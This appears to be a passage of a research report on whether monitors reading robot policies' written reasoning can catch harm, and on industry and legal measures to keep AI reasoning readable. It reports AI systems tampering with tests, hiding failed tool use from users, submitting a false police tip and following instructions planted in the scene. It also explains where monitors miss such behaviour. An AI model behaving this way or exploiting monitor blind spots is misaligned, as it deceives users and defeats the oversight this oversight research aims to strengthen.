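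The network learns to predict images, like captions, from demonstrations that mostly go well, so it will tend to draw the plate safely in the rack even when the arm is about to knock over a glass. An image that shows an accident should stop the robot, but an image without one is weak evidence of safety. Overseers would also need to apply the test that Trinh and colleagues used on text, changing the predicted image to see whether the arm follows it. CoT-VLA generates its movements after the image, as AutoVLA and ORION do after their text, but this order alone doesn't show that the movements depend on the image.

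A path that the policy draws could differ from the actual movement in the same way, but the action chunk can't, because it is the movement. Software can convert the chunk into a path through the room and check its distance from people before the arm starts, without needing any reasoning from the policy. However, this check reaches only as far as the chunk does. An arm that moves at half a metre per second covers only 25 centimetres in a 500 ms chunk, while a driving policy that plans 6.4 seconds ahead gives the software a much longer path to check. For arms, a drawn path is useful mainly for showing the movement planned after the current chunk, and the software can compare it with later chunks as the policy produces them.

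Developers may keep such paths for reasons other than oversight, because the gripper's path across the image was the most useful single kind of reasoning text in the VLABench experiments. Paths are also short, since ten points need only 20 numbers, or 30 with depth. Adding one line that names the subtask and the object would reveal some hazards that a path can't show, with much less text than a full ECoT passage.

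## What a monitor reading robot reasoning could and could not catch

Text that names the robot's subtask is useful for oversight only if it helps a monitor catch something the monitor would otherwise miss. OpenAI has measured this benefit for language models. The robot experiments are smaller, and the benefit seems to depend heavily on the kind of harm.

### What reading the reasoning adds for language models

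To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did, which is often hard to determine. Guan, Wang and colleagues use three kinds of test to work around this problem in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The test suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

An intervention test changes the prompt and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D in 25% of runs without a hint and 85% of runs with a hint that D is correct. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must have caused at least 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets a full detection score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers in those runs.

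A process test uses a problem that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one example, the model has to work out the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts have listed three ways to do it. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which one from the text.

In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. For example, a model that passes every test on an impossible coding task must have tampered with the tests, and the monitor has to detect the tampering.

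The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of runs with the target behaviour that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other runs that it correctly clears. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and 10 of 100 honest ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Tossing a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0. (For intervention tests the formula is slightly more complicated.)

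If the number of honest runs rises from 100 to 9,900, this score stays at 0.72, whereas F1, a more common measure, falls from 0.84 to 0.14. Researchers can therefore use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. But the score doesn't reflect the increase in false alarms, which now number 990 for every 80 real ones. If a home robot made one call a second, a monitor with the same error rates would stop it needlessly about six times a minute.

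Guan and colleagues gave their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, a model's reasoning alone, its actions alone (tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer), or both. The monitor did much better with only the reasoning than with only the actions, and generally did best with both. Longer reasoning also tended to be easier to monitor.

Guan and colleagues did find real misses in Flaky-tools, a set of tests in which the model can't complete its task because its tools fail or essential information is missing. The model misbehaves if it hides this from the user. The monitor probably missed these cases because a model doesn't need to reason in writing to tell a simple lie. Robots can also do harm without much reasoning. The researchers used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models.

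*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the public intervention and process tests to another language model. The outcome-property design looks easiest to copy for robots, because a simulator can record whether the arm hit something or picked up the wrong object.

### A wrong object or goal

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot for the water bottle, and a bottle of drain cleaner is beside it. If the policy writes "pick up the drain cleaner", a monitor that also has the instruction can spot the mistake from the words alone. If the policy writes only "pick up the bottle", the monitor can't tell which bottle it means. If it writes "pick up the water" and the arm goes to the drain cleaner, the text wrongly indicates that the robot is following the instruction.

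Limits on speed and force wouldn't stop the robot from grasping the wrong bottle, because it could do so with a smooth, normal movement. A separate vision model could identify the bottle without any text, but it might not detect which one the robot was reaching for until the arm was close.

A monitor usually has time to stop the robot, which has to reach for, lift and carry the bottle before anyone can drink from it. Even text that the policy writes during the movement could come early enough. On the RoboMME counting tasks that Lu and colleagues timed, a monitor would have about 700 ms to read a new ledger entry and stop the arm before the movement ended.

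Reading the text probably helps most with this hazard, at least for policies whose text affects which object they go for. Trinh and colleagues found this effect in DeepThinkVLA when they swapped object names in its text.

### A misread scene

If a car's policy writes "proceed because the light is green" at a red light, the sentence looks fine by itself. A monitor can catch the mistake only if it has its own view of the road.

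Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 explanations from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and judged 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 made claims that the camera images didn't support, such as placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, six were incoherent, and some had more than one of these faults. Without the camera images, a monitor could reliably detect only the incoherence.

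The explanations were reliable more often for routine driving. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 explanations about keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding. A monitor's average accuracy can likewise overstate the protection it gives in the hardest cases.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a monitor called TRUST that receives the policy's camera images as well as the words written so far, and estimates whether the finished text will be correct. In driving, it flagged 86.4% of incorrect texts and cleared 89.7% of correct ones, which gives a g-mean² of 0.78. For DeepThinkVLA's manipulation text, the rates were 83.6% and 86.6%, or 0.72. These scores measure how well a monitor detects incorrect text, not how well it predicts that the robot will do harm, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, labeled the texts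 as correct or incorrect. When GPT-5.6 Sol labeled a sample of 100 driving scenes instead, TRUST flagged 71.2% of the incorrect texts.

TRUST can also steer the policy towards better wording when it predicts an error. In a test on 888 simulated driving clips, steering reduced collisions from 144 to 136, but the drop was not statistically significant. In the 300 clips where the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route, collisions fell from 46 to 32. This implies that they rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588.

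In manipulation tasks, steering corrected many of DeepThinkVLA's claims about what it was holding or about to do, but the policy's success rate hardly changed (from 78.9% to 78.3%). When the unsteered policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved that way during the next action chunk only 9.0% of the time, and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the policy may have been describing a grasp still several chunks away. The opposite movements are more worrying, because a monitor that took "release" as a forecast would often be wrong.

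Other sensors can catch some misreadings. DeepThinkVLA once generated text describing a moka pot in its gripper when the gripper was empty. A sensor measuring the gap between the fingers would have revealed the error. Radar could show that no stopped vehicle was in the lane, but it couldn't detect the colour of a traffic light.

Delay is a problem for a moving car. Each driving step with steering took about 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres. Monitoring without steering should add much less delay, because it needs only one score per word. In manipulation tasks, a step with steering took 4.4 seconds, which might be acceptable for an arm sorting objects on a table but not for one working next to people.

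### A harmful instruction accepted

If someone tells a robot to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, a monitor can read the instruction. The text the policy generates, "pick up the bleach", adds very little to what the instruction already shows.

The text is more useful when the harm depends on the scene. The instruction "warm up the can" sounds harmless, but a monitor could catch the danger if the policy writes "put the spray can in the oven". The text could also help when the instruction doesn't come from the user. An attacker might stick a note to a cupboard in view of the robot's cameras, much as attackers plant instructions for language models in web pages. A language model may write that it is following the web page. A robot policy trained on captions that don't give reasons probably wouldn't mention the note, although its next subtask might look odd to a monitor with access to the user's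 request.

Motion limits offer little protection against a harmful instruction, since a robot can pour bleach slowly and gently. But a monitor has plenty of time to check the instruction, because it arrives before the robot starts moving and a second's delay hardly matters. A planted note is harder to handle because the robot may see it in the middle of a task.

Researchers could measure this by adapting OpenAI's intervention tests. They could put the note in the scene for half the runs, see whether the robot changed course, and ask a monitor whether the note was the reason.

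### A slip during fast movement

When a wet glass slips from the gripper of a robot carrying it to the sink, the robot's earlier reasoning text may have been entirely correct. The policy could hardly have described a slip that hadn't happened yet. At the speeds Lu and colleagues measured on LIBERO, it would finish generating the next passage only after the glass had hit the floor.

Sensors are much better suited to catching a slipping grip than a monitor that reads the robot's reasoning. A finger sensor can register a change in grip almost at once, and limits on speed and force reduce the damage even if nothing detects the slip. Sensors and limits are also better suited to handling an arm's unexpected contact with a person, because the arm has to stop on contact and can't wait for the model to write a sentence about it.

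Some learned monitors also work without text. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which measures how much a policy's planned movements change from one call to the next, since erratic plans can lead to collisions. Sentinel separately uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) predict the effect of a proposed movement and estimate the risk of failure before the robot makes it. Such a monitor might detect that a grasp is likely to fail even when the written plan is sound.

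### Making the movement follow the plan

When the text names the right object but the arm is about to reach for another, software can catch the mismatch by comparing the planned movement with the text before the robot acts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a working check of this kind, SEAL, in *Do What You Say*. Their policy is a version of π0 trained to write a plan, list the steps it has completed and name the next one.

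After each new piece of text, SEAL has the policy propose up to ten sequences of movements for the next step. It plays each sequence forward in a copy of the simulator until the policy would write again. GPT-4o then compares the resulting image with the written step and accepts or rejects the sequence. In effect, SEAL looks for

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k} R(\hat{I}^{(k)}, \hat{\ell})$$

where $\hat{I}^{(k)}$ is the predicted final image for candidate $k$, $\hat{\ell}$ is the written step, and $R$ is 1 if GPT-4o accepts the match and 0 if not. To save time, the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

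On ten familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. In the version with the smallest training set, the written plans for these tasks were always correct, and most failures came from the robot's movements. A monitor that checked only whether the plan made sense would have missed those failures.

SEAL helped more in unfamiliar situations. When the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint, it succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 points more than the next-best method. They also tested new combinations of familiar tasks, such as putting objects A and C in a basket when the policy had only practised A with B, and C alone. Policies that wrote no text succeeded at these only about 15% of the time, even with the larger training sets. Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten improved SEAL's results on these tasks by 15%, with a reported latency of 347 ms at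 ten candidates.

All of these tests were in simulation, where SEAL could predict outcomes with the same kind of simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could make a bad movement look good. SEAL also needs the policy to propose at least one suitable movement. Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

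SEAL makes the movement follow the plan but doesn't check whether the plan is safe. If the policy writes "pour the drain cleaner into the glass", SEAL will help the robot pour it accurately. GPT-4o receives only the image at the start of the episode and the predicted image at the end of the step, so it could accept a movement that puts the plate in the rack but hits someone's hand on the way. A developer could add a safety check by giving a second judge the predicted images in between and asking whether anyone might get hurt.

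### Whether the text beats other warning signs

Yu and colleagues treat a mismatch between text and movement as a warning instead of trying to correct it. Their monitor gives a language model the written manoeuvre, the planned path and the path's position within its lane. The position within the lane matters because, on a right-hand bend, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was pointing.

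They tested the monitor on the 100 pairs of explanations and paths whose explanations they had judged reliable. Of the 26 paths that didn't match their explanation, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the 74 that matched. They also tested two monitors that don't read the text: SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images, and a rule based on a two-second gap to other road users. The g-mean² values below are calculated from their counts.

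| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, path and lane, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 0.62 |
| Text and path, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 0.38 |
| Two-second gap | 4 | 33 | 0.28 |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 | 0.27 |

This is the nearest robot equivalent to OpenAI's comparison, and the text-based monitor scored much higher than the two text-free ones. But there were only nine unsafe paths, and if the best monitor had missed one more, its score would have fallen to 0.53. The best monitor also had lane information that the text-free monitors lacked. To isolate the value of the text, the researchers would have to ask the same judge whether the path was safe, giving it the same path, lane information and video but no explanation.

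The comparison also excludes the 50 unreliable explanations, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. If a policy wrongly describes a lane as clear, writes that it will move over and then does so, the text and path still match. The Pinocchio critic might catch the error because it also compares the description with the camera image.

### Text that the movement never used

A policy like TacitVLA could write explanations that its action expert never reads, purely for a monitor to inspect. The text and the movement would then be separate products of the same context $c_t$:

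$$\pi(a_t, r_t \mid c_t) = \pi(a_t \mid c_t)\,\pi(r_t \mid c_t)$$

Because the text $r_t$ and the action chunk $a_t$ both come from the same backbone, the text is evidence about the action chunk even though it doesn't cause it. If the text calls the drain cleaner a water bottle, the vectors that the action expert uses may well contain the same mistake. But the text can't reveal a mistake that arises inside the action expert.

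TacitVLA's Press Button results illustrate this limit. About a quarter of its episodes failed, but it kept a correct list of presses in 99.7% of all episodes, so a monitor reading the list could have flagged almost none of the failures. Text describing the scene might better predict failures that start with a misreading of it.

To test whether a robot's written reasoning helps a monitor catch failures, researchers could have the robot generate reasoning during many runs, including some in unfamiliar scenes, and record when each failure began. They would then give two copies of a monitor the same images and planned movements, but give only one copy the reasoning. If the reasoning helps, that copy should catch more failures at the same rate of false alarms, and early enough to stop the robot. As a control, they could substitute reasoning from another run of the same task. If the monitor did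 just as well, it wouldn't be using anything in the reasoning that was specific to the current run.

The text should also have to outperform a direct reading of the backbone's vectors. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports that simple linear probes, trained only on demonstrations, can estimate a task's progress from π0.5's vectors, and that these estimates help detect failing runs. The probes need no text and no second large model. If they predict failures as well as the text does, the text's remaining advantage would be that an engineer can read what seems to have gone wrong.

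### From mistakes to intent

Yu and colleagues cite several driving accidents, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and another in which a driverless Cruise car dragged one. Nobody suggests that the software in either car was trying to hurt anyone. The main reason for monitoring language models is to detect harmful intent, but robots today mostly do harm by mistake.

A model may write down a plan to cheat, which a monitor can recognise as bad from the words. But if a robot's policy mistakes drain cleaner for water, there is no bad plan to find, so the monitor needs good sensors of its own to compare the policy's text with the world. Those sensors may be able to catch much of the danger without the text.

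This changes when a general reasoning model plans for the robot. Suppose such a model sends a VLA policy the subtasks "pick up the blue bottle" and "pour it into the pot". Each sounds harmless, and the policy's text might only repeat them. Only the planner's chain of thought might explain that the bottle contains detergent and why it should go into the soup. The robot could also follow planted instructions or claim to have finished a task that failed, as language models sometimes do.

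The language-model evidence applies much more directly to such a planner. A long plan may require written reasoning, and developers could run OpenAI's tests on the planner before connecting it to a robot. A monitor would also usually have time to read a plan that takes minutes to carry out. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, misbehaviour was easier to detect when the model was asked a follow-up question and the monitor was given the reasoning behind the model's reply. Before sending the first subtask, a robot's software could ask the planner whether anyone might get hurt.

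Reading the plan still wouldn't reveal a bad grasp or a movement that departs from the subtask. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight of an agent as a chain that continues from reasoning to action to monitoring, with each link limited in its own way. For a robot with a reasoning planner, a developer would need a monitor for the planner's reasoning, a separate check that each movement matches its subtask, and force and speed limits that work without either.

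## Whether developers could agree to keep reasoning checkable

A company that pays for a readable planner and a separate check on each movement competes with companies that pay for neither. Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, treat this as a coordination problem. Models that reason in vectors might cost less to run than models that reason in text and perform just as well. Everyone might then be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but the only developer to keep it could lose out to the rest.

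Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and his co-authors consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that which of these is needed depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society.

### A worked example with two developers

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the tax matters so much. Suppose that when one developer keeps readable reasoning, it prevents accidents and scandals that would have hurt the whole industry. This is worth $b = 4$ to each of two developers, A and B. Keeping it costs the developer a tax $t$. If $n$ of the two keep readable reasoning, a developer that keeps it gets $nb - t$ and one that drops it gets $nb$. With a tax of 7, the payoffs are:

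| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| A drops it | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Developer A gains 3 by dropping readable reasoning whatever developer B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore drop it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both kept it.

Now suppose there is a norm in favour of readable reasoning, and a developer that breaks it loses $r = 2$ in reputation. A developer will keep readable reasoning if

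$$b + r > t$$

so the norm works only up to a tax of 6.

| Tax | Gain from dropping it, before any loss of reputation | Payoff to each if both keep it | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 5 | Self-interest |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | The norm |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | An agreement with penalties |
| 10 | 6 | −2 | A law |

At a tax of 7, both developers would have reason to sign a contract that fined anyone who broke it. At a tax of 10 they wouldn't, because each would be worse off if both complied. A government might still want to require readable reasoning at that tax. If each developer that keeps its reasoning readable also saves the rest of society 4, the total benefit per developer is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is more than 10.

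Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would give up by keeping reasoning readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a co-author of the IAPS paper, reports the guesses of a miscellaneous group of technical AI safety researchers. Their median guess was that reasoning in vectors would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human level, though the answers varied hugely. The author suspects that developers will probably abandon readable reasoning if the advantage is more than about threefold. The studies of looped models that Kahn reported found savings of 50% to 90%, which would put the advantage between twofold and tenfold.

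The same author had become less sure than at the start of the project that trying to preserve readable reasoning was wise, but still leaned towards trying. The author concedes that the risk of the effort backfiring "does seem real". An agreement could backfire if the careful companies kept to it and the careless ones took the lead. It could also hold only until the tax became unbearable, after which everyone would switch at once to systems that nobody had learned to monitor. To reduce both dangers, the author wants researchers to develop methods for interpreting vectors, in case models stop reasoning in text anyway, and cheaper ways to train models that reason readably, which would lower the tax.

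### What people have proposed for language models

The nearest thing to a joint industry position is the *Issue Brief* (January 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The brief recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also recommends that, "all else equal", they avoid training chains of thought to look nice and prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

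These are recommendations, and the forum says other considerations may override several of them. It also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push developers to sanitise them.

Davies and Bearman go into more detail about what companies should report. Davies and Guest presented the first version of their list in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. It asked for outside access to chains of thought plus four indicators:

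- naturalness, or how easily a person can follow the text
- faithfulness
- detection, or how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone

In the November update, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) counts access as a fifth indicator. This includes access to details of the architecture, since a model can keep writing text that it no longer needs. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, which would avoid most of the forum's worry about publication.

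The researchers chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each out of 25. Access to raw reasoning scored 22 and architecture details 17. Architecture details got only 2 out of 5 for how realistic it was that companies would agree, because they are commercially sensitive. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, which they discussed with about ten specialists.

Davies and Bearman then audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. All three fully reported uplift and partly reported every other indicator. The claim that at least one developer has reported every indicator therefore holds only if partial reports count. The companies also use different tests, so an outsider can't easily compare them. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly because companies would learn to game them, but this leaves the problem of comparison largely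 unsolved.

Uplift could be negative, meaning that a monitor does worse when it can see the reasoning. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had a log of the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases. The monitor may have found GPT-6 Astra's explanations persuasive and not raised an alarm. An agreement that only required more text would have made this monitor worse.

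Redwood Research's proposal of 10 September 2026 focuses on architecture and covers unreleased models. Redwood asks companies to do three things. First, they would regularly report, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning or communication in vectors, using opaque serial depth as the default measure. Second, they would share evidence about monitorability roughly every six months and let third parties run their own experiments. Third, they would publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how they trade performance against monitorability. Redwood wants internal prototypes included because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development.

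Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a related argument on 16 September in an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they would preserve transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation. A developer that wanted to move away from chain of thought would first have to show that monitorability hadn't suffered. This reverses the burden of proof and is the strictest of these proposals.

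In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare on 18 November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability can't come at the expense of scrutability. Their examples are incidents from that year, including one in which Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

Accountability could matter a lot for robots, because an investigator can use text that came too late for a monitor to act on. Suppose a home robot puts detergent in someone's soup. The owner may have asked for it, the planner may have chosen it, or the controller may have picked up the wrong bottle. A log of subtasks could help distinguish these cases. But if the controller never read the subtasks, an investigator relying on the log might blame the wrong part of the system.

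### What companies have agreed to

As of late November 2026, developers appear to have made no joint commitment to keep reasoning readable. The closest agreement is the White House accord of 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

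The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the published milestones concerns chains of thought, but an auditor could reasonably ask to read a model's reasoning when checking whether a company's monitoring works. The regular meetings would be an obvious place to discuss a common standard.

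Individual companies have gone a little further in giving outsiders access. METR has examined raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms. In *AI #197*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share highly relevant architectural information with evaluators, though it warns of leaks.

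Delaney and colleagues want governments to set up verification infrastructure before any policy depends on it. Redwood suggests a way to verify an agreement without showing outsiders the architecture. Third-party evaluators would interview a company's employees, who could also report the company's false statements directly to the evaluators. This might catch a company that lied about its basic design, but it probably wouldn't settle a dispute about whether some vector counts as readable.

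The terms of access also matter. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process full reasoning traces. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

Disclosure by itself hasn't kept reasoning readable so far. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputation alone may not be enough. In the two-developer example, $r$ would have been too small to make up the difference between $t$ and $b$.

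### What robot planners send to controllers

An agreement on readable reasoning would be easier to reach if robots already used text between the part that plans and the part that moves, as some do. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, a planning model sends each step to a VLA policy in ordinary language, and the policy can write further reasoning before it moves the robot. In Figure's Helix, from February 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters instead condenses task-relevant information into one vector, and a much smaller network turns that vector and the camera images into movement 200 times a second.

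| Developer and system | What the planning part passes on |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | Text |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 (2026) | Text, generated images and vectors |
| Figure, Helix (2025) | A vector |
| NVIDIA, GR00T N1 (2025) | Vectors |
| NVIDIA, Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | Text, with images also available to the action expert |
| AgiBot, GO-1 (2025) | Codes for movement, learned from video |
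| Unitree, UnifoLM-WMA-0 (2025) | Predictions from a video model |

AgiBot and Unitree are Chinese companies. AgiBot's codes come from a fixed list, as words do, but have no meaning in any human language. Tesla describes its driving software as a single network trained end to end and has published little about how its Optimus humanoid divides planning from movement. Several of these companies have since released newer systems, so the table shows the range of designs but may not show what each company uses now.

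The differences within companies are as large as those between them. NVIDIA has built a driving model that outputs explanations in sentences and a humanoid model that passes vectors rather than text. Nothing obliges a company to keep a text interface in its next version. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest VLA model, announced on 10 November, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

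Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has speculated about AI systems planning "not in text tokens but in visuals", and says he thinks this will almost certainly be needed (Semafor, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, May 2026). A requirement that plans be written in text might therefore meet resistance even at the company whose researchers have argued most strongly for readable reasoning in language models. A company moving towards visual planning would more easily accept a requirement that plans be readable, whether as words or images.

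### Who would have to agree

An agreement among a few American companies would cover most frontier language models. Many of their researchers already share the position that Korbak and colleagues set out in a paper OpenAI's Pachocki co-wrote. His involvement in the paper didn't prevent Astra's decline in monitorability, but the researchers at least know one another and use the same terms.

Robot developers are a more scattered group. Google and NVIDIA signed the White House accord, and Google also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Elon Musk signed for SpaceXAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, but that doesn't commit Tesla, which he also runs. Figure and Physical Intelligence didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company. Tom's Hardware quotes Chinese state media as complaining that a global safety framework without China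 "is not quite global". This objection is stronger for robotics than for language models, because AgiBot, Unitree and Xiaomi all build robots or the policies that run them.

Outsiders can also change a policy after its developer releases it. OpenTau has already rebuilt Physical Intelligence's π0.6, and someone with a policy's code could retrain it with a different attention mask. An agreement among the original developers wouldn't bind a company that installs the robot in a hospital. But many small companies start from a model someone else trained. If NVIDIA made a readable subtask the default in the models it supplies, many robots might keep it even if their makers hadn't signed an agreement.

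Redwood's proposal wouldn't automatically cover robots. It applies to general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, and it defines "general-purpose" as able to do varied tasks such as maths, coding and writing. A policy like π0.5, whose text is mostly lines like "pick up the plate", would meet neither condition, but a frontier model that plans for a robot would probably meet both.

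A combined system is harder to classify. Redwood lets companies leave out an attachment that only generates images and adds no general ability. By analogy, a company could argue for leaving out an action expert attached to a frontier model, even though the action expert contributes most of the hidden depth in π0.5. Leaving it out would be reasonable if the concern is harmful planning hidden in a model's vectors, but would poorly suit someone concerned about what the robot arm does. A robot agreement would therefore have to name the action expert explicitly.

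The proposal's request about communication between agents may be more relevant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises robots that can coordinate with other robots. A developer could easily disclose whether its robots do this in sentences or vectors, and an overseer would then know whether there is a conversation to read.

### What the law already requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes close to requiring some machines to record their decisions. If a machine's control system has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and operates with some autonomy, the machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for a year so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity if a national authority asks.

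The duty to keep records would probably not cover reasoning text in most robots. Suppose a robot has a VLA policy and a separate program that stops the arm when a person comes too close. The separate program is the safety system, so the relevant record would be its distance readings and stop commands. Reasoning text from the policy, such as "Pick up the plate", would fall outside the duty. But if the manufacturer relies on a monitor that reads the policy's text and stops the robot, the text is an input to a safety decision, and there is a good argument that the manufacturer has to keep it. Lawyers could also dispute whether a policy is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training.

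The rule might require a company that uses reasoning text for safety to keep records, while a competitor that writes no text would not have to. The burden is small, since a year of short subtasks needs very little storage, but it still adds to the tax.

Cars have two kinds of recorder. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires one that logs events such as switching the automation on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason from a fixed set. A separate event data recorder keeps technical values such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. Neither has to store sentences like the ones Alpamayo-R1 writes, so an investigator could learn from the recorders that the car braked and when, but not what the driving model had described as the cause.

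The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the architecture, the number of parameters and the form of the inputs and outputs, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. With enough architectural detail, the office could estimate a model's opaque serial depth itself. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require providers to keep reasoning readable, although the accompanying 2025 code of practice mentions transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure.

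These rules would cover a frontier model that plans for robots, but probably not a narrow robot policy. The act's definition requires significant generality, and the European Commission's guidelines describe models that are trained with a large amount of computation and can generate language, images or video. A policy that outputs only movements doesn't fit that description, and one that also writes short subtasks barely does.

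### Terms that robot developers might accept

The simplest term would be a readable subtask layer. The planner would give the controller each new subtask in words, and the software would log the exact words the controller received. Google DeepMind's 2025 design already works roughly this way. A short line per subtask adds little time to slow household jobs, so the tax should be low there, and a norm might be enough in the two-developer example.

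A low monitorability tax isn't enough. Developers also need to see a benefit, and nobody has yet shown that reading a robot's written reasoning catches many accidents that sensors would miss. Figure, NVIDIA's humanoid team and AgiBot would have to redesign and retrain their systems to comply, so they could reasonably ask for that evidence first.

The term also has a loophole. A company could send the controller a sentence and a vector together, and the controller might learn to use mostly the vector. Forbidding vectors would close the loophole but rule out most current VLA policies, including π0.5.

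Disclosing hidden depth would require much less of developers. A company could publish the figure without changing its robot, and an outside evaluator could confirm it from the design. But developers would first need to agree on how to count. The figure for π0.5 changes tenfold depending on whether half-finished movements count as readable, and a company would prefer the smaller number. For robots, it might be more useful to disclose whether the policy can write to a vector memory that lasts from one call to the next, because a low figure per call is little reassurance if it can.

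Causal tests would address the loophole in the text requirement. A developer would swap the objects named in the text, as Trinh and colleagues did, and publish how often the robot went for the new object and how often it went for the old one. Such tests are fairly easy to run in simulation and apply to any policy that writes text.

Requiring a minimum score would be unwise, because a designer might have good reasons to let the controller check the text against the original instruction. Publishing the score would still stop a company from advertising explanations that don't affect the robot's arm.

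Redwood's stress tests suggest a harder version, in which an evaluator would fine-tune the policy on demonstrations where the text names the water bottle and the arm takes the drain cleaner, then measure how much training the policy needs before it does this reliably. It may well need very little, since robot policies learn text and movement together by imitation. That would be a reason not to rest a safety case on the text, though it wouldn't mean that any robot on sale behaves this way.

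### Testing what the robot does

An agreement could also regulate a robot's behavior instead of its architecture. The robot would have to stay below a given force when it touches someone, keep hot liquids away from people, refuse a set of dangerous instructions and pick the right bottle from a shelf of similar ones. The developer could let it reason in text, images or vectors if it passed these tests.

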